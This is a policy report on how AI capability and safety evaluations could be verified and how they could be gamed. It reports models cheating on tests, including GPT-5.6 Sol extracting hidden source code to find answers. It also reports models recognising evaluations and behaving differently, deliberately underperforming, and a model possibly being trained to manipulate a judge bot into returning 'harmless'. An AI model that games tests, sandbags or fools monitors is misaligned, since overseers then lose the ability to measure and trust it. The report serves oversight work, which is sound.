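Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-evident record of changes, similar to the version histories that programmers keep for software. The host would sign each entry cryptographically so that it could not secretly rewrite an old one. The record could show that the deployed model is the tested one with only a few changes, and an agreement could limit how much a host may change the model before it needs another test.

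Schnabl and colleagues built one link in such a record. Their system compresses a model inside the protected area and signs a statement that the compressed model came from the original. This proves the compressed model's origin, but not that it is as capable. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4%, while the original scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU), partly because the set-ups differed in other ways. A limit on the size of changes has a similar weakness, since a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

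A record of changes also needs a reliable starting point. The inspector can get one by re-running part of the original training. The host saves checkpoints during training and declares the code and data it used between them. The inspector then picks some of these stretches at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

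Suppose the host divided its training into 1,000 equal stretches and falsified 100 of them. If the verifier repeated 29 stretches chosen at random, about 3% of the original computation, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch. If the host falsified only 10 stretches, the verifier would have to repeat about 26% of the computation for the same chance, which would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

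Honest re-runs can also give slightly different results, because chips may round numbers in a different order. The verifier then has to control this variation or accept approximate matches, which a dishonest host could exploit. The host might also declare its real code and data but design them to mislead the verifier. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests that can detect this.

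A verifier can also re-run a sample of the evaluations whose results a developer reports. If the model is available to customers, the verifier can ask the deployed model the same questions and check whether it scores about as well as the tested one. This needs no special hardware, but it takes many questions to tell similar models apart. If one model answers 60% correctly and the other 50%, the verifier needs to ask each nearly 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

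A host could recognise the inspector's account and send the inspector's questions to the old model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspector could use an employee's account so that the questions look ordinary. They doubt this method will matter much between states, because governments will probably keep their most powerful models for internal use.

### Shared buildings and resident inspectors

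If neither side trusts the chips, they can rely more on the building's security. In a jointly trusted data centre, both sides would control what goes in and out. They could limit how much data leaves, which would make it hard to steal a large model, and employ on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world. The inspector would still need proof that the model the host brought there is the one it uses at home.

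Such a building would suit tests that are hard to specify in advance. A protected chip works best with a fixed program that both sides have approved, but a good red-teamer changes tactics after reading the model's answers and may want to fine-tune the model or look at its internals. Approving every new step would be slow, and the more the red-teamer can do, the harder it is for the host to know what information is getting out.

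The simplest option is to send inspectors to watch the developer's own staff run the evaluations. Scher and Thiergart consider this better than accepting self-reported results, but say it may be hard to give inspectors enough access to recognise the right model without creating a security risk.

They also estimate how long some of the mechanisms would take to design and implement:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
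|---|---|---|
| Prove inside a protected area that the tested and deployed models match | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Run evaluations in protected areas | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Keep a secure record of changes to the model | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Repeat evaluations on the deployed model | Medium | Less than 1 year |
| Build a jointly trusted data centre | Medium | 1–6 years |

"Medium" means the mechanism needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. The estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

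### What engineers have built since then

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The system worked, but the protected area ran on an ordinary processor and produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Generating a million tokens at that speed would take more than six days. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, including those the model reads, for one attempt at "The Last Ones". Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

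In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined describes a trial it ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI, using one such GPU, Nvidia's H100. Neither side risked secrets, since the model was the old, public GPT-2 and the questions came from a public biology dataset.

Two years later, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests with real secrets, in which the evaluators couldn't see a Google model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. Google couldn't see the model's responses either. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute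 then tested it with its own prompts.

This was 21 months after Scher and Thiergart published their estimate of one to four years, so the basic method arrived about when they expected. But the participants were cooperating, so the pilot did not have to withstand a hostile state. The test also ran in Google's own cloud, and a rival government would hardly accept a test in a data centre owned by the company whose model was being tested.

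The pilot also used Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, so a successful test can't show that the method works for a state's largest model. The largest models run on many chips at once, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Nvidia's system worked only on single GPUs when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit in June 2025. Vendors have continued to extend the technology, and in June 2026 *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced new confidential computing features across Google Cloud's hardware.

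Cyber ranges would be harder still, because all the simulated machines would have to run inside the protected area or connect to it securely. Otherwise, whoever operated the computers could watch the model's commands and work out the test.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did their work, supports an international halt to advanced AI development, so it has reason to hope that verification is feasible. But MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in March 2026, warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

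### How nuclear inspectors approached the problem

States negotiating over nuclear weapons have a similar problem with measuring equipment. If the host supplies a radiation detector, the inspector may suspect that it is rigged to give the result the host wants. If the inspector supplies it, the host may suspect that it records the warhead's design. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* therefore requires both sides to approve all equipment, which must be unable to acquire sensitive information and must perform only the agreed tasks.

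An *information barrier* is one way to meet this requirement. It combines equipment and procedures to take a secret measurement and display only an agreed, unclassified answer. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to build one together in 2007. The two countries describe the work in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

Plutonium emits gamma rays that reveal its mixture of isotopes, and the exact mixture in a warhead may be secret. The joint device measures the gamma rays, calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and shows only whether that ratio is above an agreed threshold. The designers used standard commercial components and ran the device on batteries. They wrote one version of the software in Ada and another in assembly code to learn which would be easier for the two countries to check. Ada is a high-level programming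 language, while assembly code is closer to the processor's own instructions. Ada is easier to read, but its readers also have to trust the program that translates it for the processor.

The team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its calculations, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. The team could then estimate how often the device gave false positives and false negatives in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool and said using it in a real inspection would be difficult, partly because the inspectors would not know what was in the container.

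The two countries also practised inspections between a fictional nuclear state, "Torland", and a fictional non-nuclear state, "Luvania". In 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site that stood in for Torland's weapons laboratory. The hosts put security first and answered questions but volunteered nothing. They would not explain how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals or the radiation detector would work on them. The inspectors also wondered whether the hosts could fake the measurement, and they left with an incomplete picture of the site and no suitable inspection strategy.

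Norway and the United Kingdom were allies and wanted the exercise to succeed. An AI inspector who received a model in a sealed environment, with no explanation of how the host uses it, would be in much the same position as the Norwegians, but with a less friendly host. The two governments concluded that the parties need detailed procedures before anyone visits, including agreed definitions of technical terms. Improvised visits work poorly because a cautious host restricts everything.

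They also distinguish trust from confidence. A state may trust its partner but have little ability to detect cheating, or distrust its partner and still be confident that it would detect cheating. They argue that verification has to produce high confidence however much the parties trust each other. They warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts can come to trust them more and mistake that trust for confidence in the process.

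The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* recounts a dispute between experienced host and monitoring teams over who should check the equipment. The host team wanted an equal part in the checks because a mistake could make it look like a violator. The monitors found the host's requests for explanations intrusive and refused them, which made the host less confident that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

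### Does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that AI developers' fears of exposing secrets are manageable because nuclear states had similar fears and still let inspectors near sensitive sites. But the paper is about checking how states use AI chips, which reveals less than testing what their best models can do.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that AI has nothing comparable to the physical measurements nuclear inspectors rely on, which trained experts can check against objective standards. In one of its examples, inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same on the outside. They could measure the difference in how the warheads were arranged.

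The objection is strong when applied to what a test measures, because an AI score depends heavily on the harness. Open-weight models could help a little as reference samples. Both sides can download and study these models, so they could first run a proposed test on them and see whether it ranks them correctly. That would expose a badly broken test, but it would not show whether the test works on a secret model that is more capable than all the open-weight ones.

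Identity is easier to check for an AI model than for a warhead, though, because inspectors can hash a model at any time to see whether it has changed. In London in 2011, delegates from 12 non-nuclear states and the United States discussed the British and Norwegian work and asked how inspectors could know that an object entering the process was really a warhead. Inspectors can't hash a warhead, so they have to keep it under seal and watch it from then on.

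### Checking the other side's software

Most of today's evaluation tools come from American companies, the British government or non-profits that work closely with them. A Chinese official would have good reason to be suspicious of a test built by Anthropic, and an American official would be suspicious of one built in Beijing.

Open code removes much of this problem. Inspect and Petri are open-source, so each government can read the code, build the program itself and compare its hash with that of the copy in the protected area. If the hashes match, neither side has secretly altered the program. Checking the program is easier than checking a radiation detector, which someone could tamper with on its way to the site. However, the computer running the program still needs the same protection as a detector.

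However, reading the code is a lot of work. The British and Norwegian designers deliberately built a device with one narrow task, while Inspect has hundreds of contributors and relies on other software. The two sides would have to agree on a fixed version and check every later change. They could reduce the work by removing features that the test doesn't need.

Test items are a harder problem because they often have to stay secret, so the host can't read them before approving them. It may worry that the inspector has written a grader that counts harmless answers as dangerous, or written questions that get the model to reveal military secrets.

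Random sampling could help the host detect unfair tasks. Suppose the inspector writes 200 tasks and gives the host a hash of the whole set, so that the inspector can't swap any later. The host picks 20 at random to examine, and the inspector uses only the other 180. If 20 of the 200 tasks were unfair, the host would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. A few carefully hidden unfair tasks would probably get through, and the inspector would lose a tenth of its tasks each time.

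The parties can protect military secrets by limiting what comes out of the test, as an information barrier does. Schnabl and colleagues' system releases only one combined result. If that result is the number of successes in ten attempts, it has 11 possible values and carries at most about 3.5 bits of information. Even a malicious test program could not leak a model's weights this way, since they take up billions of bits. But it could leak a small secret, such as whether the model can break a particular code.

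An inspector learns very little from a score alone, because finding out why a model failed requires the transcripts. The transcripts are also where the host's secrets are most likely to appear. The Google pilot hid the responses from the host. A state would probably insist on hiding them from the inspector instead, or from both sides.

### Building the tool together

Britain and Norway designed the equipment jointly from the start. Joint design lets each side learn why the other made its choices and object before an inspection depends on them. Two governments taking this approach to AI would build the harness, the grader and the software for the protected area together.

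Designing a test together has its own security risks. For a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, experts from both sides would have to discuss which steps are hardest, and neither government wants to teach the other. A host that helped to write the tasks would also know what to train for. Norway and the United Kingdom avoided the first problem by never discussing information that could help anyone make a weapon. They could do this because an isotope ratio was enough for their purpose, but a useful test of dangerous knowledge has to include some of that knowledge.

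A sensible compromise would be to build the shared parts with harmless tasks and let each side write its own secret tasks. Inspect already separates its datasets from the rest of the program, so this wouldn't require a new design, but it would still take time. The British and Norwegian device, which only had to measure one ratio, was not ready for real inspections after eight years. Governments that wait for a treaty before they start will likely have to rely on inspectors and self-reported results.

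Some of the groundwork can begin without a treaty. NIST is working with OpenMined to run evaluations on sensitive data using PySyft, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Allied institutes could go further by trying to break one another's set-ups, which would show whether the protection holds up.

### An AI system as the evaluator

Scher and Thiergart also propose an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that both countries would design and send into a jointly trusted data centre to test each other's models. It could change tactics as a human red-teamer does, read every transcript and report only an agreed conclusion. The countries could then delete its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector. Scher and Thiergart think AI systems that examine secrets and release only a harmless result could be possible in one to four years.

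Petri already works roughly this way, so the basic method exists, but the two sides would struggle to trust the bot. Both can read an ordinary program's code, but neither can read a model's weights and rule out a hidden instruction to favour one country or leak the information it receives. They would first have to evaluate the bot, which raises the same problems they wanted it to solve. Training it jointly would help because each side could watch what went into the model, but the two rivals would have to share their methods for building capable AI.

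The bot also has to be skilled enough to bring out a leading model's full capabilities, and Scher and Thiergart warn that models capable enough for such work may not be trustworthy. The model under test might also manipulate the bot. A host could train its model to write text that makes the judge return a verdict of "harmless", and the inspector might never find out if nobody is allowed to read the transcripts.

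Two bots might be easier to agree on than one. Each country would build its own, and both bots would examine the same model inside the data centre. Each bot could release only a verdict from a short agreed list. Neither country would have to trust the other's bot, though the host would still need strict limits on what the inspector's bot could send out. If the verdicts differed, a small team from both countries could read the disputed transcripts on site, under the same restrictions as the rest of the staff.

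## How would a test that carries penalties be gamed?

Secure hardware can prove which model an inspector tested, but it can't prove that the test brought out everything the model can do. A developer testing for itself mostly wants an accurate result, because it will have to deal with the consequences if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that could lose a licence wants a low score on tests of dangerous abilities and a high score on tests of good behaviour. A state facing sanctions wants the same scores and has more ways to get them.

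Penalties can also discourage a developer from looking for misbehavior in its own models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, and METR took this openness as a good sign. If every reported incident could lead to a fine, a company might monitor its models less closely.

### What a developer could do

The easiest way to game such a test is to do a mediocre job of eliciting the model's capabilities. A better harness and repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory bugs from 5% to 100%. A developer that reported only the 5% would be telling the truth, and a regulator would struggle to punish it because a deliberately mediocre effort looks much like a lack of time or skill.

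A developer could also train its model on the items in a test of honesty or refusals. The model could then learn to behave well in the test scenarios without changing much elsewhere. This wouldn't work for tests of dangerous abilities, because practice would raise the score, and a high score counts against the developer.

Test answers also leak by accident. In corrections to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 more cases in which the model had reached answers on BrowseComp, a web research test, in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Outsiders depended on Anthropic to look for the leaks and publish the corrections.

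Finally, a developer could choose which version to submit or which run to report. Suppose a regulator flags any model that succeeds at least three times in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% has a 17% chance of avoiding a flag. If the developer can run the test five times and report the result it prefers, the chance rises to 60%. A regulator can prevent this by making the developer register each official run before it starts, and by running its own test on the final version.

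### Volkswagen's two modes

Few AI tests carry penalties yet, so the best evidence of how such tests would be gamed comes from other industries. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Volkswagen needed an EPA certificate for each model it sold, and to get one it submitted results from a published test. In the test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, took full effect with the 2007 models. Volkswagen's managers realised they couldn't build a diesel that met the limits and would sell well in America.

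Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers wrote software to recognise the emissions test. When the car's movements matched the test's published pattern, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. The software also used the position of the steering wheel, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect the test, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

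Volkswagen added the steering wheel check after some cars developed faults in 2012. Its engineers suspected that these cars had stayed in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. Nobody turns the steering wheel when a car is on rollers, so the new check helped the software distinguish a test from a drive. The company installed the check in customers' cars through an update in 2014 and told them it was an improvement.

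The official test missed all this because Volkswagen knew exactly what it would involve. The EPA also spot-checked vehicles, but only a few dozen a year, and these checks didn't reveal the problem either.

Researchers at West Virginia University made the discovery when they tested three diesel cars in 2013 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They drove the cars on motorways, in cities and up and down hills with portable instruments on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both were well below the limit on the official test in a Californian government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road, except on hilly rural routes,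 where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The council wanted to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre. The researchers weren't looking for fraud, and the results didn't prove it. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars.

Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. Its employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered fixes they knew would not address the real cause. The regulators then threatened not to certify the company's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored his instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers. The company formally admitted the cheating two weeks later.

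An AI developer could cheat on a test as Volkswagen did without having to design a test detector, because an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Volkswagen's engineers had to design theirs, which left behind emails, documents and colleagues who had objected.

### A state with a second project

A state could pass every test honestly by declaring a laboratory whose best model is a generation behind, letting inspectors examine everything there, and building a stronger model elsewhere. Hashes would confirm that the declared laboratory uses the model the inspectors tested. Interviews might not help either, because the laboratory's staff might know nothing about the other project.

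Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement banned large training runs, cheats would work covertly and might spread a run across many sites. They think inspectors would do better to track AI chips than to search for hidden data centres. An evaluation could at most raise suspicion. For example, if a state with excellent researchers and plenty of chips submitted a surprisingly weak model, other governments would have reason to ask how it was using its chips.

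### Models that recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell a test from real use (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). They showed each model hundreds of transcripts and asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored highest in its family.

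These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, but not how often it thinks about being tested or what it does about it. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to search a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a choice. It found such signs in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures. Its main criticism is that the system card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

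Reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect whether it knows it is being tested. Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and didn't always put it into words. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

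A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same change lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and has since softened the post's title.

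OpenAI found the opposite effect. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

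The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting instructions planted by an attacker. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, a regulator relying on this test could have penalised a developer for behaviour that was less common in real use than in the test.

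Other results suggest smaller effects. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Because the effect varies in size and direction between models and tests, a regulator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score.

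At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, as *A Calibrated Instrument* also notes. That was a responsible decision for a voluntary evaluator. But the proposed American AI Security Act would let the developer proceed if the government missed its deadline, and under such a law, declining to reach a verdict could amount to approval.

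### Underperformance on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to study than test awareness because testers are looking for an ability that the model doesn't show. Researchers have shown in experiments that models can deliberately underperform. Li and colleagues list sandbagging among the reasons a capability test may not measure what it is supposed to.

Testers can look for inconsistent results, such as low scores on one dangerous subject but high scores on closely related harmless ones. They can also check whether the score jumps after a little extra training, or look for signs of concealment in the model's internal activity. Any of these findings can justify further investigation, but a model may have uneven abilities for innocent reasons, and one that passes every check may still have hidden abilities.

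A clean test record may therefore be less reassuring than it seems. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. It found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and would probably catch something worse. But METR wrote that it could worry more about future models that misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

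### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly to measure its time horizon, the length of software task it could complete half the time. The test suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

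METR normally marks such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or counted them as successes. Suppose a law applied to every model with a time horizon above 50 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Result under a 50-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, across the whole interval |
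| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unclear |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Far above |

The government and the developer could each cite a result from the same runs that seemed to prove its case. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and a regulator in a dispute with OpenAI would want better evidence.

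None of the three rules for scoring cheating works well in a law. If cheating counts as failure, a developer trying to stay below the threshold benefits when its model is caught. If cheating counts as success, the score no longer measures whether the model can do the work, although finding a flaw in a test does take some skill. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

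A law could instead treat a high rate of detected cheating as a failed measurement. The tester would fix the test's flaws and run it again, and the model would remain restricted until then. The developer would then have a reason to train its model not to cheat. The law would also need to specify the wording of the instructions, because METR believes the wording affects how often models cheat.

Later models from some companies cheat much less. The security company Gray Swan found cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But if other models react to tests as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment, some of the rates may be low because the models recognized that they were being tested.

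### When does hiding pay?

Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty. Let g be what a developer gains by hiding a result, F the penalty, and p the chance of detection. If the developer gets away with it, it keeps g. If it gets caught, it loses the gain and pays F. On average, hiding is worth (1 − p)g − pF. This is negative, so hiding doesn't pay, when

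p > g / (g + F)

Suppose hiding a bad result is worth 2% of a developer's annual turnover, and the fine is 3%, the highest percentage that the EU's AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models. The chance of detection then has to exceed 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. Changing the assumptions changes the answer considerably:

| Hypothetical case | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| Gain of 2% of turnover, fine of 3% | 40% |
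| Same gain, fine of 6% | 25% |
| Gain of 2%, fine of 3%, but the developer keeps half its gain when caught | 50% |
| Gain of 2%, fine of 3%, but the regulator also wrongly fines 5% of honest developers | 43% |
| Gain of 10%, fine of 3% | 77% |

The third case is realistic because detection takes time. Volkswagen's first rigged cars were 2009 models, and it sold such cars for years before anyone caught it. A developer that released a dangerous model a year early might have won its customers by the time it was fined.

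A regulator could probably reach a 40% chance of detecting a hidden ability if it re-examined every developer. Suppose a thorough second examination catches hiding 80% of the time. The overall chance of detection is then only 20% if the regulator re-examines one developer in four, and 40% if it re-examines half. There are only about five leading developers, so it could re-examine all of them. The 80% figure is doubtful, though, because nobody knows how often a second examination would catch a well-hidden ability.

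A state could be harder to deter. If a secret lead in AI were worth ten times as much to a government as it would lose from sanctions, the chance of detection would have to exceed 91% to deter it from cheating.

The formula also assumes that whoever decides to cheat will pay the penalty. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties and related claims, or about $7,300 for each vehicle. If cheating had earned Volkswagen $1,000 a vehicle, even a 12% chance of detection should have deterred it. But the managers who made the decision wouldn't pay the fine themselves. One of them approved the software in 2006 and told the people at the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. In the statement of facts that Volkswagen and the Department of Justice agreed on, possible fines first come up in April 2014, after the road test. Making executives personally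 liable would bring their incentives closer to the company's.

### What would make cheating harder?

*Held-out and rotating tests* stop a developer from training on the questions. But even if the EPA had kept its pattern of speeds secret, Volkswagen's software could still have detected the test because nobody was turning the steering wheel. AI models can also pick up on such clues. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that its strongest models detect invented data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. Newer models may recognize that a setting is artificial even if older ones did not. A regulator would have to keep changing the setting as well as the questions, which is expensive for tests as elaborate as cyber ranges.

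A regulator could at least check how easily models recognise its candidate tests as tests. The program from Li and colleagues measures this for any test that runs on Inspect, so the regulator could replace the most recognisable ones before a developer's licence depends on them.

*Elicitation by fine-tuning* is useful against both a lazy developer and a model that underperforms. Testers train the model briefly on good examples of a task, then test it on new ones. If its score rises sharply, it probably had much of the ability already. The developer may object that the training taught the model something new. Testers could check this by giving the same training to an older model that lacks the ability. If the older model still fails, the training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning requires more access than ordinary queries, and for biological weapons the training examples could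 themselves be dangerous. It also can't prove that the model has no other hidden abilities.

*Unannounced tests* are the closest equivalent to the road test. For a model already on sale, a regulator could use an ordinary customer account, or compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI's researchers did. Using those records would require rules to protect customers' privacy. Unannounced tests work better for checking behaviour than for measuring dangerous abilities, since few ordinary customers ask a model to attack a power station. They work worst for a model that only the developer's employees use, because the regulator has to ask for access. In the EU, the Commission's formal decision requiring access also gives the developer some warning.

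Whistleblowers can reveal things that no test measures, including a state's second project. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. But the Volkswagen case suggests that whistleblowers may come forward late. Engineers objected inside the company in 2006 and raised concerns again over the steering wheel check, but regulators heard the truth only in 2015, when they already had the road results and were threatening to withhold certification. A whistleblower law would have to protect people who go directly to the regulator at the start. Weak elicitation may produce no whistleblower, because the staff may think they ran out of time. In an authoritarian state, anyone who reported a secret project would risk far more than losing their job.

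*Liability for false statements* lets a government punish a lie without proving that the model did any harm. Volkswagen was convicted of importing cars by means of false statements about their emissions, according to the Department of Justice, and of obstructing justice by destroying documents. But a signed statement is weak evidence by itself. In January 2015, California refused to approve Audi's larger diesel cars for the next model year until the company confirmed that they did not share the Volkswagen problem. In March, Audi employees falsely told the regulator that the cars did not, and it approved them the next day.

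An AI developer's statement should be specific enough that someone could check it and a court could find it false. The developer could list every run of the test, the harness and budget for each run, and the highest score it had seen internally, and say whether it had trained on the test items. A developer that submitted a weak result while knowing of a stronger one would then be lying, and its own records would show it. If the model had sandbagged without the developer knowing, the statement would be honest but wrong, so the law would also have to require the developer to check for sandbagging and describe how it checked.

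## How standardised would the tools have to be?

A signed list of harnesses, budgets and runs shows a regulator how a developer got its score. The regulator still has to decide which harness and budget should count, because the same model can pass with one set-up and fail with another.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day in September 2026. Its "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.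 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

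If a law required a licence for any model that scored above 80%, Astra would need one at every effort level if the regulator used the Provider Adapter, but at none if it used the Standard harness. A larger budget would not close the gap, because the best Standard run already cost more ($26,098) than the best Provider Adapter run ($18,817).

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its own developer's tools. It now plans to report both. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities should care more about the higher score, since customers get the developer's tools too. But relying on a developer's features gives the developer some control over the test. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so an inspector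 using the adapter would have less evidence of how the model reached its answers.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticised the official harness in July. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. When Astra came out, many reports still compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake.

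### Broken questions

Even with an agreed harness, a benchmark's problems may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

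The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One test rejected every solution that didn't include a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the full set of 500, even though three experts had independently checked every problem when OpenAI created the set in 2024.

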